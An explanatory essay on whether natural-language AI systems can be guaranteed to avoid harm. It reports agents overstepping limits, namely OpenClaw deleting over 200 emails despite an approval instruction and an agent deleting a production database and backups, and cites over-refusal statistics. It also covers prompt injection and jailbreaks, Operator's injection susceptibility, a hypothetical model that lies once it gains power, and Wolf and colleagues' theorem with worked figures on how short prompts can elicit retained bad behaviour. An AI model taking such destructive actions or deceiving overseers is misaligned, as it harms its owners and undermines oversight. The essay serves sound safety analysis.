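# Whether a general-purpose AI controlled in natural language can be guaranteed to avoid harmful behaviour

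## What is being claimed, and what would count as a guarantee

General-purpose AI systems can attempt a very wide range of tasks without being designed for each one. Most now run on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. People control these systems in natural language, by writing or saying what they want in ordinary words, and no fixed list of commands limits what they may ask. Some researchers, officials and developers hold that nobody can ever guarantee that such a system will avoid harmful behaviour. Others answer that several imperfect safeguards used together, or strict limits on the tools the system can use, give as much assurance as anyone needs. A good deal of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by "guarantee".

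The programmer of a mail program with three buttons, for archive, delete and mark as read, can list everything the program will ever do. She can put a confirmation box in front of the delete button, test it, and show that no sequence of clicks will send a message, because the program contains no code for sending. Nobody can write such a list for an email assistant whose owner tells it to "deal with my inbox". The phrase could cover answering a landlord, paying an invoice or throwing away four years of old mail. The owner may not have decided which of these she meant, and much of the reason for having an assistant is that she doesn't have to.

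Something close to this happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems behave as people intend. She was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text). According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. Screenshots that Willison (2026) described show it running a command to trash everything older than 15 February outside a list of mail to keep, while Yue typed messages asking what was going on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. No attacker was involved. Yue's explanation, in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), was that her instruction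 was part of the conversation and was lost during context compaction, when software shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text a model can take in.

### How a language model receives instructions

Software splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model continues the text one token at a time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains how such a model works as an assistant. The input is a conversation, a list of messages that each have a role: "system" for OpenAI, "developer" for whoever built the application, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies, and "tool" for a program's output. To act, the model writes a message addressed to a tool, such as a browser. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation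 as a new message. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. OpenAI warns that some tool calls have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

The developer's rules, the owner's request and the text of every email the assistant opens therefore reach the model as one stream of tokens, in which only markers distinguish the roles. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two downloadable models, describes special tokens that separate messages and keywords that name each message's author. OpenAI trained these models to resolve conflicts in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Such training makes a model more likely to respect the order but does not force it to. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber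 Security Centre, David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The wording of a message does not determine whether it is an instruction either. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) illustrates that the same email can be material to summarise under one request and an instruction to act on under another.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how 14 openly available models handle conflicting instructions from up to five sources (an operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool's output and a saved note), scoring almost 1.9 million replies. The conflicts were over harmless matters, such as how to spell the field names in a piece of data. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When an operator's policy in the opening system message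 conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen model usually followed the later one, while the gpt-oss models usually followed the operator's if they followed either. By a keyword count, at most 3% of replies to a two-way conflict flagged or hedged it. The leading commercial models were not tested and may well do better. But an operator's rule at the top of a conversation is still only part of the text the model receives, and its influence depends on the model and on what comes after.

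### The claim in three properties

The sceptics claim that no system can combine open-ended language input, general capability and a strict guarantee. General capability means that the system can carry out most of what people might ask. A strict guarantee is an assurance that, given stated assumptions, a defined harmful outcome cannot occur for any input.

In *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023), Millière, a philosopher at Macquarie University, defends a somewhat weaker version of the three-property claim. Millière argues that a language model must be good at following arbitrary instructions in ordinary language to be useful and versatile, and that attackers exploit this ability, so robustly constraining it would make the model less useful. Millière calls the problem "intrinsically difficult" rather than impossible, bases the explanation partly on hypotheses about how models learn from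 their prompts, and allows that a radically different architecture might resist the attacks now known.

Other published trilemmas make different claims from this one. In *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (2025), published on Schneier on Security, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier argue that an agent can have only two of the properties "fast, smart, secure". They say a fast and smart agent cannot verify its inputs, a smart and secure one has to check everything slowly, and a secure and fast one has deliberately limited abilities. The three-property claim does not involve speed, and their version leaves room for an agent that is safe because people check its work at length. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) is a narrower mathematical result about filters that rewrite prompts before the model receives them. It does not rule out other protections, such as changes to the model itself.

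Removing general capability and natural language one at a time helps show how much the claim depends on each. A thermostat that accepted any sentence in any language but could only set a temperature between 5 and 25 degrees would lack general capability. Its guarantee would hold whatever anyone said to it, because the hardware fixes the range. A computer's command line keeps the capability but replaces ordinary language with exact commands. This removes doubt about what a command means and makes it easier to prove things about a particular program, but even an expert can erase a disk with one mistyped command. The claim therefore seems to depend more on generality than on language. Natural language adds uncertainty about what the owner meant and about whose words the system is acting on.

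The usual replies to the sceptics give up different things. Layered safeguards, which combine training, filters and monitoring, keep the open input and most of the capability but replace the strict guarantee with a low rate of failure. Narrow tooling uses ordinary software to limit the actions a system can take, which makes the system somewhat more like the thermostat. A very cautious filter also blocks legitimate requests, a problem called over-refusal, and so narrows both what people can ask and what they get. Human approval takes the owner's time and attention, and its strength depends on where it is enforced. Yue had asked for approval in a message. If the mail software itself had refused to delete anything without a click from her, losing the message would not have mattered.

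A strict guarantee concerns a *defined* outcome, so somebody has to define "harm" before an assistant can be guaranteed to avoid it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a paper on which rules about a model's output a program can enforce, argues that particular policies can be enforced exactly, but that this does not support a general promise of perfection. "The assistant will never send mail to an address outside this list" is a candidate for a strict guarantee, but "The assistant will never do anything harmful" is not yet one, whatever the technology, because it does not specify a definite set of outcomes.

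### Three routes to harm

A guarantee also has to cover the ways in which harm can arise, and these differ in who, if anyone, intends it.

In the case of a misunderstood request, nobody does. OpenAI's example in the *Model Spec* is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Plain mistakes in carrying out a task that the system understood correctly, such as a wrong dose of medicine, belong here too for most purposes. With a jailbreak, the user is the adversary: he writes an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. With prompt injection the user is usually the victim. A third party places text in an email, a web page or a job applicant's CV, and the model wrongly treats that text as an instruction. (Usage varies. Millière applies "prompt injection" to jailbreaks as well.)

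Success against one of these is weak evidence of success against the others. When OpenAI (2025) updated Operator, an agent that used a web browser on its owner's behalf, it listed separate safeguards for harmful tasks, mistakes and prompt injection, and tested them separately. In the tests of harmful tasks, the model refused every request for illicit activities, prohibited financial activities or searches for sensitive personal data, but it also refused 13% of requests it should have accepted. When tested on asking for confirmation, it did so in 94% of cases, including all those that involved a financial transaction. In the prompt injection tests it was susceptible 20% of the time, not counting the effect of a separate monitor that could pause it. The product is now old and the figures are only of historical interest, but a reader who saw only the perfect refusal scores would have misjudged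 how far to trust Operator with an email from a stranger.

### What the model says, what it does and what happens

Guarantees also differ in whether they cover the model's text or its actions. A guarantee that the model will never write out a recipe for a nerve agent covers text, and enforcing it requires judging what a passage means, however it is phrased. Actions can be restricted without that judgement. For example, software outside the model can check the recipient of every outgoing email against a list, regardless of what the model wrote or why. David C recommends emphasising safeguards that constrain what the system can do and do not themselves rely on a language model. Otherwise, he warns, a successful prompt injection can do whatever damage an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

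The third kind of guarantee, and the one people want, is about what happens in the world, such as that nobody loses money, misses a court date or comes to physical harm. A rule about the AI's actions does not ensure this. An inbox assistant that cannot send or delete anything can still misreport the landlord's deadline, and its owner may act on the error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* argues more generally that complying with a specified rule does not establish that the wider activity is safe, and adds that withholding information can also cause harm.

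A bad output from the model also need not cause harm if something else stops it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that training "can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors", and notes that the *Model Spec* describes the model, while users interact with a whole product, which includes monitoring and other layers. A guarantee should therefore specify whether it covers the model, the product or the consequences.

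### Why a low failure rate is not a strict guarantee

To state the difference between the two kinds of assurance in two lines, let *X* be the set of all possible inputs and *H* the set of harmful outcomes.

- Strict guarantee: for every *x* in *X*, the outcome lies outside *H*, given the stated assumptions.
- Statistical assurance: for inputs drawn from some distribution *D*, the outcome lies in *H* with probability at most ε.

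The statistical version permits failures, and it is silent about inputs that *D* makes rare or leaves out.

Small failure rates also add up. If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, then *N* attempts all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* = 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 63% over 10,000 attempts and 95% over 30,000. A developer who tested the same system on 1,000 requests before releasing it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

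In practice the probability varies from one request to the next, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the general form, 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). Test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to bring out the bad behaviour. The researchers found that these highest probabilities grow with the number of queries predictably enough to forecast. Predicting from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. Statistical assurance done this well can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it provides an estimate that is usually accurate to within a factor of ten, for queries of the same kind as those in the test, from adversaries who do not adapt.

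The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful. If many failures share a hidden cause, they will cluster, so the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives, but more of them happen together when they do occur. Attackers break the assumption in a more worrying way, because they learn from each attempt and can reuse any input that works. This is why Willison, the software developer who described prompt injection in 2022, wrote in 2025 that in application security "99% is a failing grade". For misunderstood requests, where nobody is trying to cause a failure, 99% might be tolerable or even good, depending on how much harm the remaining 1% does.

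Engineers in older fields have had to decide how often a failure can be tolerated. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on showing that the systems of large aircraft are safe, sets lower rates for more severe failures. A failure with major effects, such as a significant loss of safety margin, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for hazardous failures, which may kill a small number of people, and once in a billion for catastrophic ones, which involve multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last limit was derived from an accident rate of about four per 10 million hours caused by aircraft systems. The target became fewer than one, and on the assumption that a large aircraft has 100 failure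 conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each was allowed a hundredth of that rate.

This is statistical assurance, so the formula applies. At one in a billion per hour, 10 million hours of flying carry a 1% chance of a given catastrophic failure. But the standard specifies the unit of exposure and the severity, and the FAA generally considers a purely numerical analysis insufficient. It accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and in that case it relies on a disciplined design process. It also asks manufacturers to show that no single failure leads to catastrophe.

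The numbers would be hard to apply to an AI agent because an attacker, unlike turbulence, deliberately searches for the one input that causes a failure. The rule about single failures is easier to apply. In Yue's inbox, one lost sentence was enough to cause the failure, and an engineer could have objected to that design without knowing how often sentences get lost.

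## The argument from ambiguity: an Australian Army study of language as a way to command machines

Yue's assistant lost a clear instruction. More often, the instruction reaches the system intact but can mean several things. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (Freestone, 2026) uses this ambiguity to make a general case against commanding machines in ordinary language. Jamie Freestone wrote the study for the Australian Army's research centre, but the views are his own and not official policy. He expects that "while the models will improve, the medium (NL) will not", where NL means natural language. If he is right, no progress in AI will produce an agent that people can reliably command by talking to it.

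### From animal signals to programming languages

Freestone starts from biology, defining communication as a sender's attempt to command a receiver, and command as control of another's behaviour without direct force. On this view, how honest a system of signals is depends on the interests of the creatures that evolved it. Bees have little reason to mislead their genetic sisters about where pollen is, whereas a cat exaggerates its size to a rival by arching its back. Human language evolved among people who sometimes cooperated and sometimes competed, so he expects it to suit neither pure honesty nor pure deceit.

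Speakers also leave out whatever they think the listener can supply. His example is "She didn't like those and we all know why", which makes sense at a dinner table but means almost nothing to a stranger. In another example, which he borrows from the psychologist Steven Pinker, people are told that Ralph is an elephant, that elephants live in Africa and that elephants have tusks. They will conclude that Ralph lives in the same Africa as the other elephants but has his own tusks. This doesn't follow from the three statements, so listeners infer it from what they already know.

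Freestone then compares systems of communication by how complex their commands can be, how ambiguous they are and how much context the receiver must supply. Ordinary language, military orders and programming languages all allow long and complex commands. Ordinary language is always somewhat ambiguous and relies heavily on context. The designers of programming languages removed almost all ambiguity and required programmers to spell out everything the machine needs. Military orders fall in between. Fixed formats, phonetic alphabets and readback, in which the receiver repeats the message, reduce ambiguity, and soldiers' common training supplies much of the context. Even so, vague orders contributed to the charge of the Light Brigade and to the Battle of Gettysburg. Specialists who want machines to read orders have proposed "battle management languages" that exclude the ambiguities of natural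 language, but according to Freestone none yet serves both people and machines.

An agent has to cross this gap every time it acts, by turning a loose sentence into something exact, such as code, clicks on a web page or a request to another program with a fixed set of fields. Freestone worries that the owner's intention may be lost in the process. His example is "book me flight to Melbourne next Wednesday, some time around 7, economy". Next Wednesday may be the coming one or the one after. He also asks how close to 7 pm the flight has to be, which details are missing, and whether the agent may guess them. But the command doesn't include "pm". Freestone assumes it, as most readers would, though the traveller might have meant 7 am. With two possible dates and two possible times, the command could mean four different bookings, or eight if 7 could be the arrival time. An airline's booking form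 avoids this ambiguity by listing flights, each with one date and one departure time, although the customer can still choose the wrong one.

The evolutionary part of the argument seems to support its conclusion less than the rest does. Conflicting interests explain why people deceive each other, but the traveller isn't trying to deceive her assistant. Her command is ambiguous because it is short, which is clear without a theory of where language came from. The history of deceit is more relevant to prompt injection, where someone is trying to mislead the AI.

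### Dijkstra's objection to programming in English

Programmers had a version of this dispute half a century ago. From the 1960s, many expected programming languages to become increasingly like English, until anyone could program a computer. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought this was a mistake. His *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1978) challenges the assumption that people's work gets easier when the machine takes over more of it. He points out that communicating across an interface is itself work, and that a badly chosen interface can add to the work on both sides. This is why engineers had come to prefer "narrow interfaces". He also argues that Greek mathematics stalled because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that mathematics advanced when people such as Descartes and Leibniz designed formal symbols.

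Freestone cites the note among works that blame ambiguity for the failure of natural-language programming. Dijkstra's own complaint is slightly different: natural language is hard to check. A formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, so it is easy to rule out a great deal of nonsense. In our native tongues, he writes, we easily make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". For example, an owner with three bank accounts can tell an assistant to "move everything to the other account", which is grammatical even though there is more than one other account.

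Dijkstra ended by guessing that machines programmed in Dutch or English would be as difficult to make as to use. His guess about making them has held up poorly, since developers have done it by training models on text. Freestone takes up his guess that they would be difficult to use.

The note also contains a concession that is awkward for both of them. A machine that accepts only formal language is still, in Dijkstra's words, a "faithful slave" that will carry out nonsensical instructions. Error messages catch many slips, but not a well-formed instruction to do the wrong thing. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted its production database by running an exact command on the wrong server. (*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models some of its tests of AI agents on this incident.) Formal language can ensure that the machine does what the command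 specifies, but removing ambiguity doesn't ensure that the command specifies what anyone wanted.

### What Freestone recommends, and what it costs

Freestone would encourage the Army to use language models for summaries, translation, searches of internal databases and similar office work, where an error has insignificant or minor consequences. He counts the stakes as high if the consequences would be "moderate" or worse, and would keep the models out of that work. He would give agents strict permissions and not let them act autonomously in open-ended settings. He would forbid them to issue orders, operate a person's computer or communicate with other agents, and would require a human to approve any output that leads to action outside the system. An agent might still sort incoming information into important and unimportant, because at worst it would put something in the wrong category.

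He also proposes ways to make commands clearer, and is candid about what each one costs.

| Remedy | Price, on Freestone's account |
|---|---|
| Structured prompts, in which users fill in a fixed format | Less of the flexibility and ease of use that make these systems attractive; jailbreaks become harder but remain possible |
| Back briefing, in which the system restates the order and the user confirms it | Slower work, perhaps a narrower range of requests, and refusal of some legitimate ones; no assurance that the system then does what it restated |
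| Training staff to write precise prompts | A barrier for ordinary users, close to making them learn a programming language |
| Further training of the model on the organisation's own material | Access to more data, some of it sensitive |
| Continual learning from each user, which he describes as not yet possible | New risks, including the rapid loss of what the model learned earlier |
| Freezing the model so that it adapts less | More predictable output, but less flexibility |

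These remedies mostly sacrifice generality or convenience, as the three-property claim would suggest. Back briefing sacrifices relatively little, and Freestone calls it a minimum safeguard. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a stricter form, in which the model only proposes an interpretation of the request, the user confirms it, and fixed software outside the model carries it out. This removes one weakness that Freestone points out, because the model cannot execute anything other than the confirmed action.

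The person who confirms is then the weak point. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, but someone who nearly always clicks "yes" has little reason to keep reading them carefully.

### How often models guess

Unlike the parser of a programming language, a model can use context to infer what its owner probably meant, or it can ask. Either ability might make up for the defects of natural language, and in 2026 several groups measured how well current systems do this.

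Ji and colleagues gave agents 69 kinds of software maintenance job, such as deleting stale branches of a project or rolling back a release. They kept the environment and the correct action fixed and varied the wording, which gave 2,208 prompts. When the instruction named its target exactly, the agents did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest description of the target, this fell to 9%. Vagueness about the intended action had a smaller effect, lowering the figure from 51% to 29%, so the models could often infer the action when they knew the target. Across the five combinations of model and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), agents acted on the wrong thing or did more than they should have in 27 to 46% of all runs, or 56 to 68% of those in which they acted. They acted about as often when the possible damage was wider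 and irreversible.

The researchers had turned off confirmation for individual actions, and the models they used are well behind today's best. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It covers five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, with 20,160 runs in all. With complete instructions, the agents obeyed the rules of the task in 98.7% of runs and succeeded in 76.5%. When the instructions left out the rules, the agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, but every finished run broke at least one rule. That result is harsh, since nobody had told the agents the rules, although a careful employee might at least have asked before opening a store of passwords. The high compliance with complete instructions suggests that the agents seldom broke rules out of disobedience.

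The agents received no answers to their questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing each run in which an agent asked with the same agent's results on the complete instructions. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% where the rules were missing, because the agents rarely asked about the rules. Back briefing has the same limitation. The owner can correct what a restatement mentions, but if neither she nor the system has thought of a rule, she may confirm the order and discover the omission later.

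How readily a model asks for clarification seems to depend a good deal on its training and harness, which developers can change. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Ji and colleagues found that a single model asked in 32% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, report that models overwhelmingly answer ambiguous questions directly, even though they can often recognise the ambiguity when told to judge it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. They propose training models with separate rewards for when to ask and how.

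An assistant that asked about everything would be useless, so a fair test has to penalise needless questions as well as failures to ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline or ask about the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Where the requested action was ambiguous, scores ranged from 19 to 53%. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better than older ones at holding back, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back.

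Models could therefore become much better at handling natural language without contradicting Freestone's prediction about it, though general progress doesn't automatically bring that improvement. Even a much better score would provide only statistical assurance.

### Orders that are meant to be open

People also work from ambiguous orders, and armies sometimes leave orders open on purpose, a practice called mission command. An Australian Army Research Centre account of it describes junior commanders in the Pacific War who used their initiative within clear limits. Freestone answers that soldiers belong to a network of obligation, guilt and punishment that makes their communication trustworthy, whereas nobody can court-martial an AI agent. Punishment gives a soldier a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help him work out which guns his commander meant. The officers of the Light Brigade were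 accountable in every way that Freestone lists, and they still charged the wrong guns.

Nobody expects a guarantee from soldiers. *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), a blog post that calls perfect control of AI impossible, describes the idea of a human whose behaviour is flawlessly constrained by formal policy as both untenable and horrific. Freestone holds machines to a higher standard than armies apply to people. He thinks it would be a problem if machines only matched the risk of misunderstanding that armies tolerate between humans. That standard may be wise for weapons, but most human travel agents would fail it if it were applied to booking flights.

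### Too many situations, and no complete definition of harm

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025) that developers can't know how a system will behave even when its owner's request is perfectly clear. His reason is that people can type anything they can think of, and tests will only ever cover a tiny part of it. Arithmetic supports him. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27 of them.

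Arvan then compares a model that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power at a particular moment and to lie afterwards. The two behave identically before that moment, so no test can distinguish them in time. There are infinitely many such delayed functions, and he concludes that safety testing can provide at best an illusion of safety. He would rely instead on the police, armies and social incentives that keep people in line.

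A proof can establish what a program will do on inputs nobody has tested, because it works from how the program is built. In the same way, one line of algebra proves that twice any whole number is even, without anyone checking every number. A trained model is also a fixed calculation, and its developer has all of it, so Arvan's truthful model and his delayed liar would differ somewhere in their parameters. That difference would be hard to find among a trillion parameters, and nobody can yet prove that a large model is honest. But the difficulty is in understanding the calculation, and it isn't necessarily insurmountable just because there are so many possible prompts.

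The number of delayed functions doesn't show that they are likely, either. There are infinitely many hypotheses on which a bridge stands until next Tuesday and then collapses, and engineers rightly give them little weight. Somebody who fears the delayed liar needs a reason to think that training tends to produce it, and there may be good ones. Arvan's own remedy also assumes that those who have responded to deterrence so far will go on doing so, which is the kind of inference he rejects. He does establish that a clean test record can't be a strict guarantee.

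Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, locates the gap in the definition of harm. Let *O* be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and *I* the information in a system's specification. The entropy H(*O*) measures, in bits, the average uncertainty about whether a situation is harmful. The mutual information I(*O*;*I*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

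I(*O*;*I*) < H(*O*),

so some uncertainty always remains. Standard information theory gives only "less than or equal to", with equality exactly when the specification settles every case. Young gets the strict inequality from the premise that harm is external to the specification, and so must contain information that the specification lacks.

This premise assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a camera that films it captures the whole bit despite being external to the coin. Something external to a specification may escape it, but doesn't have to. Young only sketches a proof, and conjectures more broadly that no formal system can guarantee alignment while concepts like harm have several meanings.

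Young's medical example is more persuasive than the theorem. A system told to minimise harm can direct treatment to five patients with moderate injuries or to one with severe injuries. Minimising the total harm and minimising the worst individual harm may lead to different choices, and even a perfect forecast of each patient's outcome wouldn't show which goal is right. Doctors and patients disagree about values here, so anyone writing a longer specification would have to take a side. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write a complete definition of harm. A hospital can still block one defined harm, such as a dose above a fixed maximum.

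### Which guarantees ambiguity rules out

A simple example shows that ambiguity rules out a guarantee that the system will always carry out its owner's intention. Two travellers type the same words into assistants that hold the same information about them, but one means this Wednesday and the other means Wednesday of next week. If the assistants book straight away and treat identical inputs alike, one traveller will get the wrong day. A larger model would not help, because only the traveller knows which day she means. The assistant, like a human secretary, can find out by asking, but only if it realises it needs to ask and the traveller has made up her mind.

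A guarantee can still hold, as the thermostat's does, if it doesn't depend on interpreting the request. For example, a payment service that refuses every purchase above $500 enforces that limit whatever "next Wednesday" means, but it also refuses the $600 flight that the traveller wanted.

Harm is difficult to prevent when it depends on what the owner intended. One owner may want four years of mail deleted, while another would consider it a disaster. To block only the unwanted deletions, software would have to identify them, which again requires interpreting an ambiguous request. It can instead block all deletions or keep deleted mail recoverable for a month. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the production database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that depended on them. A block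 on deleting anything in production would have prevented this, however the agent had interpreted its instructions.

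## The argument from prompting: a 2023 theorem that any behaviour a model retains can be brought out

In a jailbreak, the user's request may be clear, but the developer has trained the model to refuse it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied a simplified mathematical description of a language model. They proved that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it altogether, some prompt will bring it out, and that prompt can be short. The proof uses little more than Bayes's rule. It is harder to establish how closely real systems match the description.

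### A language model as two writers

For a given kind of behaviour, such as politeness, Wolf and colleagues use a function *B* that gives every sentence a number from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score is the average of *B* over the sentences it might produce, weighted by their probabilities. A prompt changes those probabilities and so changes the score. A well-trained model may score close to +1 without a prompt, but there may be a prompt that brings its score close to −1.

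They then split the model's output into two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part would give to the same text, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. The model is then like a lottery that picks one of two writers to produce the whole text, a rude one with probability α or a polite one otherwise. This picture has some basis in how models are trained, because the training text comes from many sources, some of them abusive, and a model that has learned to continue them all behaves a little like a mixture of their writers. On this picture, safety training lowers α.

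A prompt then works as evidence about which writer won the lottery. After a prompt *s*, Bayes's rule gives the odds in favour of the bad part:

odds = α/(1 − α) × P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*)

If the rude writer was a thousand times more likely than the polite one to have written *s*, the odds that the writer is the rude one rise a thousandfold. The model's next sentence will reflect the new odds, although its parameters have not changed.

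The remaining quantity, β, measures how fast such evidence builds up. Each new sentence that the bad part produces adds the logarithm of the ratio P₋/P₊ to the logarithm of the odds. The two parts are "β-distinguishable" if the amount added averages more than β, however much text has gone before. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

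### The theorem and an example

Suppose that the bad part's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Theorem 1 states that for any margin ε there is a prompt after which the average score of the whole model falls below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4),

with natural logarithms. To prove this, Wolf and colleagues consider *k* sentences from the bad part, for which the logarithm of P₋/P₊ averages more than β*k*. At least one particular sequence must reach the average, and that sequence is the prompt. Once it is long enough to outweigh the initial rarity of the bad part, the model behaves almost exactly as the bad part would. The term log 1/α is the cost of overcoming the rarity, and the other two terms are the cost of getting within the margin.

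For example, suppose the bad part's weight α is about 1 in 485 million, so that log 1/α = 20, and suppose β = 10 and ε = 0.1. The three logarithms add up to 20 + 2.3 + 1.4 = 23.7, and dividing by β gives about 2.4 sentences. Each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad part by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Two sentences make the parts roughly equal in weight, and a third raises the odds to about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the bad one.

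Suppose that better training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer. This adds log 1,000 = 6.9 to the sum, but only about 0.7 to the number of sentences an attacker needs in the prompt. The improvement would look enormous on ordinary requests, but the attacker would hardly notice it. He does not need many attempts, because the prompt itself raises the failure rate.

The formula gives a sufficient prompt length, but shorter prompts may also work. A cap on prompt length is therefore not a reliable defence, although Wolf and colleagues note that it could help in theory. The theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists. An attacker still has to find one without direct access to the bad part.

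### Preset prompts, conversations and repeated sampling

Developers often put their own instructions at the start of every conversation. Wolf and colleagues prove, on some further assumptions, that these instructions lengthen the prompt an attacker needs roughly in proportion to their length. With the values the researchers later estimated for one model, ten sentences of instructions would add about 20 sentences to the bound on the attacker's prompt.

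Conversations also favour the developer somewhat. A model that begins by refusing adds its refusal to the text, which counts as evidence for the polite writer. The user then has to outweigh everything the model has written so far, though the theorem shows that this is possible with enough persistence.

In best-of-*n* sampling, the developer generates *n* replies and shows the user only the one a judge scores highest. This adds (log *n*)/β sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. With β = 10, generating a thousand replies adds 0.7 of a sentence, the same as making the bad part a thousand times rarer. The result holds even if the judge scores every reply perfectly, because a long enough prompt makes all the replies bad. But it assumes that the judge has to choose one of them, so it doesn't apply if the judge can withhold them all.

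### The experiment on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They took Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model that Meta released in 2023, and fine-tuned (further trained) copies of it on statements that exhibit a bad behaviour. They did this for two behaviours from an existing collection, one concerning agreeableness and the other attitudes to immigration.

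The researchers first compared a bad copy with the original chat model, which served as the good part. They estimated β at about 20 for agreeableness and about half that for immigration. They then gave the chat model increasing amounts of text from a bad copy and classified the first sentence of each reply by hand. After one sentence of bad text, all the replies were still good. The researchers estimated (1/β) log 1/α at 3 sentences by fitting how the model's predictions converged on those of the bad copy, and the behaviour turned bad at around that length. A default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

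The two measurements are not fully consistent. Wolf and colleagues put log 1/α between 18 and 30, so a ratio of 3 implies a β of 6 to 10 for agreeableness, well below the 20 of the first measurement. The chat model also played a different role in each. It could stand in for the good part because it kept behaving well when given the first kind of bad text, but it did not when given the second kind, which came from a different copy and differed in form. No one could have predicted from the theorem which kind would work.

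The version of Llama 2 without safety training had an estimated β of only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, which would help an attacker. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if log 1/α rose from 5 to 20 while β rose from 2 to 10, the ratio would fall from 2.5 sentences to 2.

The experiment shows that the mechanism in the proof can operate in a real model. It does not show how easily prompts can bring out harmful behaviour in today's models, because it used Llama 2, which is long obsolete, and tested two tendencies of speech rather than any dangerous skill.

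### Where the proof may not apply

The paper's abstract states the result for any behaviour that has a finite probability of appearing, but the theorem also requires the model to have a component that keeps producing the behaviour once it starts. For example, a program might ignore its input and print a polite sentence, except that once in a million times, at random, it prints an insult. The insult has a positive probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply because no part of the program keeps printing insults once it starts.

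The theorem requires α, the weight of a persistently bad part of the model, to be above zero. The last step of an ordinary language model's calculation gives every token some probability, so a developer can't hope to reduce the probability of any bad sentence to exactly zero. But this does not establish that α is above zero, which Wolf and colleagues assume. As supporting evidence, they report that a simple classifier using the internal representations of Llama models could tell good statements from bad with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviours. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that they have a part that persistently produces bad statements.

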